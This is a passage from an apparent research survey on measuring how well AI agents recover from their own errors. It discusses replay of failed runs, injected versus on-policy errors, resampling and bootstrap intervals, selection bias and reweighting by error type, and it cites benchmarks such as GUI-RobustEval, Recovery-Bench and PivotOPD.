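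Keeping only the runs that replay successfully three times probably favours short runs. If each action has a 99% chance of having its original effect, all three replays will work for 55% of 20-step runs but only 22% of 50-step runs. The remaining test cases may underrepresent the long tasks on which recovery matters most.

Live websites are harder to restore because the experimenter doesn't control the server. In the flight task, fares change and seats sell out, so a replayed click on the third search result could select a different flight. A snapshot of the agent's computer doesn't restore the fares, seats or booking, which are stored on the airline's computers. Researchers therefore mostly use simulated websites and virtual machines, which they can reset.

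Hidden state can also differ when the screen looks right. For example, Bang and colleagues note that a configuration file can change while the screenshot stays identical. Visible mismatches can cause new errors too. In one of their cases, an agent had tried to return a presentation to an earlier state, but the mouse pointer was now hovering over an alignment button. The agent clicked the button without first selecting the text. In another case, a terminal window covered the font menu, and the agent continued as if the menu were still open. An experimenter's imperfect replay could cause the same kinds of errors, which would count as failures to recover.

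Researchers can check a replay by seeing whether it reproduces a known result. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed complete runs from τ²-bench and compared the outcomes with the benchmark's scores. The outcomes matched in all 100 telecom runs and 116 of 120 retail runs, but in only 80 of 100 airline runs, so the paper omits replay results for the airline tasks.

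### Errors from twelve desktop agents

Bu and colleagues built the GUI-RobustEval benchmark from about 1,500 failed runs, whose root causes human experts sorted into 11 types. In each of its 1,216 test cases, a failed run is cut off 0, 1, 3 or 5 steps after the root cause. To set up a case, the software loads a snapshot of the run's starting state and replays the steps up to the cutoff. Human annotators confirmed beforehand that each replay reproduced the recorded state.

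In the history given to the tested agent, Bu and colleagues keep only a summary of each action and an executable command, so the agent may not see the reasoning that led to the mistake.

They report how often agents completed the task from each cut point, and how often agents recognised the error immediately after taking over:

| Agent | 0 steps after error | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | Recognised error |
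|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| UI-TARS1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |

The first two rows show that a higher success rate need not mean better recovery. Adding Jedi-7B, a small model that finds the right place on the screen to click, more than doubled GPT 5.1's success rate immediately after an error but hardly changed how often GPT 5.1 recognised errors. The improvement probably came from more accurate clicking, which helps with any desktop task. To measure how much the errors lowered each agent's success rate, we would also need its success rate on the same tasks without them.

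The decline from left to right is more informative, because it compares each agent with itself. Most agents lost roughly 40% to 50% of their success rate between the earliest and latest cut points. Bu and colleagues suggest this happens because the environment drifts further from the goal and the additional history misleads the agent. The environment and the history change together in this design, so the results can't show how much each contributes.

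On average, five leading agents had much more difficulty recovering from errors in planning or in judging how much of the task was complete than from low-level slips such as a misplaced click. A benchmark made up mainly of slips would therefore overstate how well these agents recover from the mix of errors in the failed runs.

### A weaker model's terminal sessions

In *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), Letta, a company that builds long-running agents, used failed runs from only one model, gpt-4o-mini. The model had attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench, which agents solve by typing commands into a terminal. Letta then had five other models start from the environments and actions the failed runs left behind: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4.1.

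These models solved an average of 26.3% of tasks from a fresh start and 11.2% from the failed states, a relative drop of 57%. Inheriting another agent's mistakes may not explain the whole drop, because Letta doesn't say whether the two averages use the same tasks, and tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed are probably harder than average.

If gpt-4o-mini solved 10% of all tasks and the stronger models could solve all of those too, the stronger models would average about 18% from a fresh start on the remaining tasks. Only the drop from 18% to 11.2% would then be due to the failed states. If gpt-4o-mini solved 17% of the tasks, selection alone would explain the entire drop. Letta doesn't report gpt-4o-mini's score, so the failed states could account for anything from a small drop to the full 15 points.

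The ranking also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score from a fresh start (34.8%) but came third when started from the failed states. GPT-5 scored only 20.2% from a fresh start but came first from the failed states. The model with the lowest fresh-start score, o4-mini, did much better than GPT-4.1 at recovery.

Letta concludes that recovery is an ability unrelated to general problem-solving strength. Five models are too few to show this, and the ranking could have changed because the tasks changed. For example, Claude's lead might have come from tasks that gpt-4o-mini could solve too. Still, GPT-5 and o4-mini both reason at length before they act, and GPT-4.1 doesn't. Their better results fit Tsui's finding that reasoning models correct far more of the errors in their own turns.

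The conference abstract *Recovery-Bench* describes the same benchmark but adds no figures. It reports that GPT-5 "significantly improves" in recovery scenarios. Letta's original account reports an improvement only in GPT-5's rank, so the phrase doesn't show that GPT-5 solved more tasks from failed states than from fresh ones.

All the failures in Recovery-Bench are natural, but none comes from a model being tested. GPT-5 may rarely make the mistakes that gpt-4o-mini made, and may easily spot them. Recovery-Bench therefore measures how well a model takes over from a weaker one, as when a user switches to a stronger model after a failed attempt. It is weaker evidence of how well GPT-5 would recover from its own mistakes.

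### Separating the damage from the history

Letta also tested whether the models struggled because of the damaged environment or because of the record of what had happened. It started the models from the failed states in three ways:

- with the environment alone
- with the environment and a summary of the earlier actions
- with the environment and the full list of actions

When models received only the environment, they succeeded less often than from a fresh start. Their success rate fell further with a summary and was lowest with the full list of actions.

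With the same tasks in every condition, we can divide the total loss into two parts. Let $S_{\text{fresh}}$, $S_{\text{env}}$ and $S_{\text{full}}$ be the success rates from a fresh start, from the damaged environment alone, and from the damaged environment with the full history. Then

$$S_{\text{fresh}} - S_{\text{full}} = (S_{\text{fresh}} - S_{\text{env}}) + (S_{\text{env}} - S_{\text{full}}).$$

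If these rates were 30%, 20% and 12%, the damage would account for a drop of 10 percentage points and the history for another 8. Letta reports only the order of the three settings, so we can't calculate the actual size of each drop. Selecting hard tasks could inflate the first difference, but it wouldn't affect the second if both settings used the same failed runs.

The harm from the history is surprising, because the history also shows which files have changed and which approaches have failed. A model that starts with only the environment has to discover this for itself. The misleading parts of the history may have outweighed the useful ones. Its length may also have caused some of the harm, since a long context can make models less accurate even if it contains no errors, and Letta didn't control for length.

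Researchers could separate the two causes better by adding a fourth condition, in which the environment is clean but the model sees the failed history. They would have to tell the model that they had reset the environment, or the history would contradict what it found there. Any drop in success compared with a fresh start would then come from the history's content or length.

A test that gives an agent only the environment would probably overstate how often it recovers from its own mistakes, because an agent continuing its own run also has at least the recent part of its history. Giving the agent gpt-4o-mini's full history is closer to ordinary use in one respect, but that history contains a different model's reasoning and habits.

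### Returning to an earlier state

Bang and colleagues replayed successful runs rather than failed ones and introduced errors partway through. For each of five agents, they picked a step in one of its own successful runs, restored the state at that step, and had a second agent take a wrong action. They then tested whether the original agent would return the computer to its state before the error. They call these failures "genuine", and the runs are on-policy up to the error.

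The errors themselves are artificial. According to the paper's appendix, the second agent used the same model as the tested one but was prompted to go off track deliberately. It saw the correct next action and had to choose a different one that led somewhere completely unrelated to the task. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not make a minor mistake". A model with this prompt is a different policy, so it may take actions that the tested agent would almost never take.

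Bang and colleagues also removed cases where the state after the error looked very similar to the state before it. This left mainly obvious errors, such as a switch to an unrelated window, and excluded subtle ones like a wrong word in a form field.

They count a state as recovered only if it meets two conditions. The final screenshot must match the earlier one almost exactly, scoring at least 0.99 on an image similarity measure where identical images score 1. The remaining actions of the successful run must also complete the task when replayed from the recovered state, which can reveal damage that the screenshot doesn't show.

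Without any instruction to go back, agents rarely met this definition. These are the average recovery rates on OSWorld over three sets of test cases, by the maximum number of steps allowed:

| Agent | 2 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
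| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Bang and colleagues infer that agents lack the tendency to recover and that more steps don't help. But the rates for the first three agents fall steeply as the limit rises, which suggests that the measure misses some recoveries. An agent that closes a window opened by mistake and carries on with the task will match the earlier state only briefly. After ten steps it may have nearly finished the task, yet it would count as not having recovered. An agent could also complete the task by a different route without ever returning to the earlier state.

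In another condition, agents received a screenshot of the earlier state and an instruction to restore it. This raised the recovery rate by an average of about 18 percentage points across the Linux and Windows tests. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents have a latent ability to recover that they don't normally use. The result shows that agents can often undo a wrong action when they know which state to return to. But these agents had been told that something had gone wrong and shown what the correct state looked like. An agent that makes a mistake in ordinary use has neither piece of information.

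The researchers also tried this kind of recovery on agents' own errors during ordinary tasks. A language model monitored each run and triggered a return to an earlier state when it detected an error. Success rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. It fell from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B. Each condition had only two runs, and the differences were often no larger than the spread between runs, so these results are weak evidence that such recovery helps or harms any of the four models.

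### Failure states in robotics

Researchers who work with simulated robots can restore states more exactly, because the simulator records the position and motion of every object. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected natural failures from a single robot policy and checked that every test restart matched the recorded physical state exactly. They still had to reconstruct the gripper controller's internal state from the robot's earlier actions.

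Training started from the same policy that produced these failures, so the errors were on-policy at first. Training on human corrections raised the recovery rate on 240 unseen failures by 29.4 percentage points, compared with the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. But in an exploratory test from normal starting positions, the corrected policy's success rate was 30 points lower than the original policy's. Tests that start only from failures would not have shown this drop.

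*FSR-Bench*, another robot benchmark, generates new failures that resemble observed ones. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how far objects were from their intended positions in failed runs by several policies. To create a test case, they draw an offset from the distribution of these measurements, apply it during a normal run, and let the simulated physics determine what happens next. This method can generate unlimited test cases, with errors occurring at roughly realistic frequencies, but it works best for errors that a few numbers can describe. Fitting such a distribution to the ways an agent can misunderstand a spreadsheet would be much harder.

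### States that no agent can repair

Some restored states are beyond repair, which limits the recovery rate that any agent could achieve. Of the 129 errors that Dokme and colleagues kept, 57 had a demonstrated fix, 15 had no fix, and the other 57 may or may not be repairable, so the highest possible recovery rate is between 44% and 88%. An agent that recovered from 30% of all 129 errors would have recovered from between 34% and 68% of the repairable ones.

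Naagarajan and Streif provide related figures for several benchmarks. For each failed run, they restored the state after every step and applied the benchmark's reference actions, which are the changes a correct solution would make. They looked for a point after which these actions could no longer produce the desired result. The last column shows the share of failed runs with such a point:

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Agent's model | Goal became unreachable |
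|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | 30 | Mistral-24B | 0.0% |
| τ-bench airline | 154 | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4% |
| τ-bench retail | 442 | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 198 | CoderForge-32B | 7.6% |
| τ²-bench retail | 60 | GPT-4.1 | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench telecom | 199 | GPT-4.1 | 87.4% |

Naagarajan and Streif call this share "recoverability" and report that it ranges from 7.6% on the coding tasks to 87.4% on telecom. The name is confusing because a higher figure means more runs reached a state that the reference actions could not rescue.

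Some of the 87.4% of telecom failures counted as irreparable may have been repairable. The reference actions contain only the steps needed when nothing has gone wrong. If an agent enables roaming on the wrong phone line, replaying the reference actions will enable it on the right line but won't disable it on the wrong one. The final database won't match the target, although one more action would fix it. The figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of irreparable failures.

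The coding figure is especially uncertain. It counts runs in which the tests still failed after the researchers applied the reference repair. When they checked only whether the reference patch could still be applied, 52.4% of runs counted as unrecoverable. A patch may fail to apply only because the agent has edited the same lines, and a programmer could undo those edits. The paper also states that the stricter test located a decisive step in 120 of the 198 runs, which is hard to reconcile with a share of 7.6%, or about 15 runs.

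In the main τ-bench data, the goal remained reachable throughout 530 of 596 failed runs. In most of these, the agent stopped too early or handed the customer over to a human. Another agent that starts from the end of such a run may have a task to finish but nothing to repair. If it finishes, a benchmark that measures only task completion will count this as a recovery.

Irreparable damage could also explain part of the decline at later cut points in GUI-RobustEval. With each additional step, the original agent is more likely to have done something irreversible, such as overwriting a file or sending a message. To distinguish this from weaker recovery, researchers could look for a working repair from every cut point and exclude the cases where they find none before comparing agents.

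## Resampling from a model's own mistakes

An experimenter can also restore a state that the tested agent reached after making an error, and let the agent continue from it many times, so that the errors studied are on-policy. The original run shows only whether the agent recovered that one time, but repeated continuations let the experimenter estimate how likely it is to recover from each error.

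### The procedure

1. Run the policy on a set of tasks with its usual prompt, tools and sampling settings.
2. Locate errors in the runs, whether or not the agent went on to repair them.
3. For each error, keep the history up to and including the wrong action and its result, and restore the environment to match.
4. Let the policy continue $k$ times with fresh random sampling, and apply the recovery criterion to each continuation.
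5. Average the results for each error, then average those averages over all the errors.

Shen and colleagues continue runs in this way to measure an agent's chance of success. They give the agent the recorded messages with nothing added and allow it only the steps left in the original run's budget.

Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if continuation $j$ from error $i$ recovers and 0 if it doesn't. With $n$ errors, the estimate is

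$$\hat r_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_{ij}, \qquad \hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat r_i.$$

When some errors have more continuations than others, averaging the recovery rates of each error can give a different result from pooling all the continuations. Suppose an agent recovers in 9 of 10 continuations from one error and in 10 of 40 from another. The average of the two rates is 57.5%, but the pooled rate is 38%, because pooling gives the harder error four times as much weight.

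### How precise the estimate is

Eight continuations from one error tend to end the same way because they share the same damage, history and often misunderstanding, so they are not independent observations of how well an agent recovers. This tendency can be strong in ordinary repeated runs. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It failed all eight attempts on 83 tasks, succeeded in all eight on 10, and had mixed results on the other 35.

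Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from random sampling of the answers. With errors in place of questions,

$$\text{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the recovery probabilities between errors and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between continuations from the same error. Drawing more continuations shrinks only the second term.

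Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of recovering from half of its errors and a 10% chance of recovering from the other half. Then $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.1225 and $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.125. For a sample of 100 errors, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Continuations per error | Correct standard error | If all continuations were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
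| 8 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

With eight continuations per error, the correct 95% interval extends about 7 points on either side of the estimate. Treating the 800 continuations as independent would give an interval less than half as wide.

In this example, about half of the total variance lies between errors. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the corresponding share, between questions, for agents that answered each question 64 times. On GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use, the share ranged from 30% to 77%, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions.

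A *bootstrap* gives a suitable interval. The experimenter draws $n$ errors at random with replacement, keeps all the continuations from each drawn error, and calculates the recovery rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups this way. If a task contributes several errors, the experimenter should resample tasks instead, since errors on the same task may be related too. Shen and colleagues do this because they use up to three runs of each task.

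*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that confidence intervals based on the normal distribution are unreliable with few data points, even when the formula accounts for grouping. Bootstrapping a small set of errors has a similar problem, because resampling 15 errors can't produce kinds of error that are missing from the sample.

For a fixed number of runs, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend more questions with fewer attempts at each. This advice needs adjusting for recovery experiments, because finding and restoring an error usually costs much more than one further continuation. If it costs $c$ times as much, minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

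$$k = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

In the example above, if each error costs as much as 16 continuations, the best choice is about four continuations per error.

### Cutting before or after the error

The procedure keeps the wrong action in the history so that the agent has an error to recover from. If the experimenter cuts the run just before that action, the agent chooses again and may avoid the mistake. Redrawing the action many times from that point measures how often the error recurs, which is the probability $\pi(e \mid h)$ in the definition of an on-policy error, but it doesn't measure recovery.

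Bang and colleagues used the earlier cut in a preliminary experiment. They took OSWorld tasks that the agent EvoCUA-32B had failed, had a language model mark the step at which each run went wrong, and restarted the agent one step before it. The agent was more likely to succeed from there than from the start of the task, especially when it had few attempts. They call this "ideal recovery", but they had undone the error for the agent, so the result shows the value of returning to a good state without showing whether the agent can get there itself. They also counted a task as solved if any of up to five attempts succeeded. By that measure, an agent with a 30% chance per attempt would solve 83% of tasks given five attempts.

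The two cuts are related. Let $q$ be the probability that the error recurs, $S_e$ the chance of completing the task after making it, and $S_o$ the chance after any other action. From the earlier cut, the agent's chance of success is $qS_e + (1-q)S_o$. The loss in success between the two cuts is therefore

$$qS_e + (1-q)S_o - S_e = (1-q)(S_o - S_e).$$

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success after making an error and an 80% chance otherwise. If it makes the error 5% of the time, its chance of success drops from 76.5% to 10% when the error occurs. If it makes the error 95% of the time, the drop is only from 13.5% to 10%. The error is equally harmful in both cases, but comparing the two drops would make the frequent error look almost harmless.

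### Rare slips and errors that repeat

A mistake can be a rare slip or one the agent repeats nearly every time it reaches the same point. In the earlier example of confusing airline pages, the agent made most of its mistakes on pages it nearly always misread, and it seldom noticed those mistakes.

To tell the two kinds apart, the experimenter can resample the action about 20 times from the earlier cut. Checking the next few steps also helps, because Macar and colleagues found that ideas removed from a model's reasoning often reappeared later.

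In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeated errors are harder to detect. They asked models questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. When a model's most probable answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers meant the same thing and *inconsistent* otherwise. This is a strict criterion, since an error that a model makes in 90% of samples would appear in all 15 only about a fifth of the time.

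They then measured how well several methods distinguish errors from correct answers. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, where 0.5 is chance:

| Detection method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Variation in meaning between sampled answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
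| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same classifier combined with one for another model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Every method did worse on self-consistent errors. Measuring the variation between answers was bound to fail, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer has no variation to measure. Asking the model about its own answer is the method most like an agent checking its own work, and its AUROC was 0.09 to 0.15 lower for self-consistent errors across four models and both sets of questions.

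These results support the argument that a model has trouble noticing errors that come from a stable misunderstanding. Using a second model's activations improved detection, which suggests that some of the difficulty is specific to the model that made the error. But scores were still lower for self-consistent errors, so those errors may also be harder to detect in general. The experiments used single answers to factual questions, whereas an agent can sometimes see the result of its mistake, which might correct a misunderstanding that rereading an answer would not.

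Tan and colleagues tested models from 1 to 72 billion parameters in two families and found that larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If agents follow the same pattern, a more capable agent will make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them will be ones it tends to repeat and overlook.

### Seventy-two mistakes in a simulated household

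*PivotOPD* applies resampling to ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an egg. The simulation has a solver that uses its full state to calculate the shortest solution to the task. A *pivotal mistake* is an action that makes this solution longer or makes the task impossible, so the researchers could find these mistakes without a human or a language model as judge.

The untrained Qwen3-8B failed 111 of 140 tasks, and 72 of the failed runs contained a pivotal mistake. The researchers restored the state after the first such mistake in each run. Four policies then continued from it eight times each, with the turns that remained out of 30. A continuation counted as a recovery if it completed the task. The last three columns count the mistakes for which a policy's recovery rate was higher than, lower than or equal to the untrained model's:

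| Policy | Recovery rate | Higher | Lower | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.3% | – | – | – |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 20.3% | 20 | 4 | 48 |
| Trained to avoid pivotal mistakes | 45.8% | 47 | 6 | 19 |
| Trained to avoid them and to recover (PivotOPD) | 72.7% | 60 | 0 | 12 |

The full PivotOPD method improved recovery from most of the mistakes, so a few easy cases can't account for its high average.

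Only the untrained model was recovering from its own mistakes. For the trained policies, the same mistakes may be off-policy. Standard distillation lowered the mistakes' median probability from 0.999 to less than 0.00001, so at least half of them would fall below a 1% threshold afterwards. Similar mistakes remained likely, however. The distilled model failed about seven in ten of the same tasks, and in about half of the 72 it made the same kind of mistake again.

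The 72.7% figure therefore shows how well the PivotOPD policy continues after another policy's mistakes. Its rate on the mistakes it still makes could be higher or lower. Measuring that rate would require running the trained policy, collecting its new mistakes and resampling from them.

The researchers also compared the two cuts for the untrained model. It completed the task in 8.2% of continuations from just after the mistake and in 6.9% when it could choose the mistaken action again. A second chance didn't help, as we would expect if it nearly always repeated the mistake. (The median probability of 0.999 points the same way, although it would be high almost automatically if the researchers calculated it after the reasoning that led to the action.)

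When the solver replaced the mistake with the correct action, success rose to 59.0%. When the mistake remained and the solver chose the next two actions instead, success was 58.3%. So most of the loss was repairable, but the untrained model rarely took the actions needed to repair it.

A bootstrap that resampled whole runs gave a 95% interval of 3.8% to 13.0% for the 8.2% figure. Treating the eight replays of each of the 72 mistakes as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 6% to 10%.

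### Why failed runs give too low a rate

All 72 mistakes came from failed runs, which makes the untrained model's measured recovery rate too low. Each original run was only one sample of how the agent might continue after its mistake, so keeping only the failures removes many of the mistakes from which the agent usually recovers.

Take 100 errors, half with a recovery probability of 0.8 and half with a probability of 0.1. The true mean is 45%. In the first run, the agent fails to repair about 10 of the 50 easy errors and 45 of the 50 hard ones. An experimenter who keeps only the unrepaired errors has about 55, and hard errors now make up 82% of the sample instead of 50%. Resampling from these 55 gives an expected rate of

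$$\frac{10 \times 0.8 + 45 \times 0.1}{55} = \frac{12.5}{55} \approx 23\%.$$

The fresh continuations improve on the original runs, in which the recovery rate for these errors is 0% by construction. But the estimate of 23% is still only half the true value, and drawing a thousand continuations from each error would make it more precise without correcting the underestimate.

More generally, if the mean recovery probability is $\mu$ and its variance between errors is $\sigma_b^2$, the expected rate among unrepaired errors is

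$$\mu - \frac{\sigma_b^2}{1-\mu}.$$

The bias disappears only if every error is equally easy to recover from. Selecting errors that the agent did repair causes the opposite bias and would give an expected rate of 72% in this example.

Sampling errors regardless of what happened next removes the bias. If the experimenter keeps all 100 errors, the expected recovery rate is $(50 \times 0.8 + 50 \times 0.1)/100$, or 45%. If only 55 can be tested, choosing them at random also gives 45% on average. *GTAGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents play a video game, includes all 565 first errors that it categorized, whether or not the agent recovered within the next ten decisions. It counts inconclusive cases and recordings that end too soon as not recovered, which can lower the rate even without biased sampling.

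We can bound the bias in *PivotOPD* because the untrained model completed only 29 tasks. If all 29 runs contained a pivotal mistake, the model would have recovered from 29 of 101 first mistakes, or about 29%. Its true recovery rate is therefore probably between 8% and 29%.

The selection also favours the trained policies. Mistakes that the untrained model usually repairs were less likely to enter the set, so the trained policies had few opportunities to do worse. This can't explain the whole advantage of the full PivotOPD method, because the method's rate would still have been about 52% if it had failed on all 29 additional mistakes.

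### Locating errors with a judge model

Most environments have no solver, so a person or a language model has to find the errors. During training, *PivotOPD* uses a language model to read each run and suggest up to five turns where the agent went wrong. At least one suggestion fell within one turn of the first pivotal mistake identified by the solver in 77.8% of failed runs, averaged over two such models. Random suggestions would have done so in about 31%. This accuracy may be enough for training, but a recovery experiment needs one exact cut point.

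Judges identify the exact wrong step much less often. *FALAT* (2026), a method that searches through the dependencies between steps, found it in 46.0% of runs in one dataset and 29.1% in another. Judges can also be inconsistent: when Shen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the same 20 runs three times, it gave the same answer all three times for only six. Sometimes there may be no single right answer, because, as *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) points out, small errors can accumulate into a large one.

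A wrong cut point changes what the experiment measures. If the judge marks a step before the real error, the agent can avoid the error, so the result combines how often the agent repeats the error with how often it recovers. If the judge marks a sound step, the continuations measure ordinary performance. Suppose an agent recovers from 45% of its errors and succeeds 90% of the time after a sound step. If a fifth of the marked steps are sound, the measured recovery rate is 54%.

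The judge can also bring back selection by outcome. *PivotOPD* gives its judge each run's outcome. A judge told that a run failed may be more likely to flag a mistake, and it may miss one that the agent repaired two steps later. Hiding the outcome helps, but the judge can often infer it from the end of the run. An experimenter could show the judge only the steps up to shortly after each action, but the judge would then miss errors whose consequences appear much later.

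### The cost of collecting errors for each model

Shen and colleagues ran an agent 1,200 times on 150 coding tasks but studied just 47 failed runs, partly because they kept only the 21 tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. They then drew 15,576 continuations, or 331 per run, to trace the chance of success through the whole run. Drawing eight continuations from a single error in each run would have required 376.

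Small differences between agents take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for 500 coding tasks, in which detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per task and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Recovery experiments usually have far fewer than 500 errors.

The experimenter has to repeat this work for every new model, because models tend to make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's errors were self-consistent.

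Using different errors for each model also makes comparisons less precise. When two models face the same errors, the experimenter can compare their results error by error, as Miller recommends for exam questions, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out. If the two models' recovery rates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 across errors, this pairing halves the variance of the difference. Without pairing, the experimenter needs about twice as many errors for the same precision.

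## How the source of errors biases a recovery rate

Collecting new on-policy errors for every model takes so many resources that many researchers will keep injecting errors or reusing those of other agents. A recovery rate measured this way can differ greatly from the agent's rate in ordinary use. Researchers can estimate part of the difference and correct for it, but only if they know what causes it.

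### A recovery rate is an average

Let $\rho(e,h)$ be the probability that an agent recovers from error $e$ in history $h$, with the environment in the matching state. Let $D(e,h)$ be the share of test cases with that error and history. The expected recovery rate is

$$R = \sum_{e,h} D(e,h)\,\rho(e,h).$$

The agent determines $\rho$, but in an injection experiment the experimenter chooses $D$. Two experimenters can therefore test the same agent correctly and get different recovery rates.

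The choice of $D$ matters only if some errors are harder to recover from than others, and Duan and colleagues provide evidence that some are. They trained a program to predict whether an agent would recover, using only the task and up to five steps ending with the error. On 238 errors from tasks outside its training data, the program was right 74% to 77% of the time, depending on which of three agents had made the errors. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 56% to 67% of the time. So part of the difference in difficulty is already apparent when the error occurs.

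### Two parts of the gap

Researchers usually sort errors into types. Let $p_{\text{inj}}(x)$ be the share of injected errors that belong to type $x$, and $r_{\text{inj}}(x)$ the agent's recovery rate on them. Let $p_{\text{nat}}(x)$ and $r_{\text{nat}}(x)$ be the same quantities for the errors that the agent makes in ordinary use. The gap between the two overall rates is then

$$R_{\text{inj}} - R_{\text{nat}} = \sum_x \big[p_{\text{inj}}(x) - p_{\text{nat}}(x)\big]\,r_{\text{inj}}(x) + \sum_x p_{\text{nat}}(x)\,\big[r_{\text{inj}}(x) - r_{\text{nat}}(x)\big].$$

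The first sum is the effect of injecting a different mix of types. The second is the effect of differences within each type.

Suppose every error is either loud, meaning it produces an error message, or silent. An agent recovers from 90% of injected loud errors and 20% of injected silent ones. The experimenter injects mostly loud errors, but most of the agent's own errors are silent. The agent recovers from only 10% of its own silent errors, which are harder for it than the injected ones.

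| Set of errors | Loud errors | Silent errors | Overall recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 80% of errors, 90% recovery | 20% of errors, 20% recovery | 76% |
| Injected, in the natural mix | 20% of errors, 90% recovery | 80% of errors, 20% recovery | 34% |
| The agent's own | 20% of errors, 90% recovery | 80% of errors, 10% recovery | 26% |

The recovery rate measured on injected errors is 50 points too high. The different mix of errors accounts for 42 of those points, and the difference in recovery rate within silent errors accounts for the other 8.

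This split depends on which factor we change first. If we first change the recovery rate for silent errors and keep the injected mix, the overall rate falls only from 76% to 74%. Changing the mix then accounts for the remaining 48 points. Both calculations are valid, so researchers should state which one they used.

The split also depends on how finely researchers divide the errors. A model responds to the text in its context, whoever wrote it, so if recovery rates differ within a type, the errors or their histories differ in a way the types don't capture. For example, the injected silent errors might be wrong values in a form, while many of the agent's own are wrong assumptions about what the user wants. If researchers counted these as two types, some of the 8 points would become part of the difference in mix.

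### Reweighting and its limits

An experimenter who knows the natural mix can correct for the first part of the gap by giving each injected error the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{nat}}(x)}{p_{\text{inj}}(x)}.$$

In the example, each loud error gets a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and each silent error a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The weighted recovery rate is 34%.

The corrected rate is less precise, because it now depends mainly on the few silent errors. A common measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*. For 100 injected errors, it is

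$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(80 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 4)^2}{80 \times 0.25^2 + 20 \times 4^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{325} \approx 31.$$

The 100 errors therefore give an estimate about as precise as one from 31 errors drawn from the natural mix. The standard error of the weighted rate is about 7 points. It would have been about 4 points if the experimenter had injected 20 loud errors and 80 silent ones, so it helps to find out the natural mix before injecting errors.

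The natural mix of errors is an estimate. If an experimenter finds 40 silent errors among 50 natural ones, the 80% share has a standard error of nearly 6 points. The agent's recovery rates for the two types differ by 70 points, so this alone adds about 4 points of uncertainty to the weighted rate.

For desktop agents, Bu and colleagues compared the mix of error types in the runs of 12 agents with the mix in existing datasets. Other researchers could cautiously use such figures to reweight recovery rates by error type. The test cases in GUI-RobustEval come from failed runs, so errors that agents usually repair are probably underrepresented. Any one agent's mix may also differ from the combined mix of all 12.

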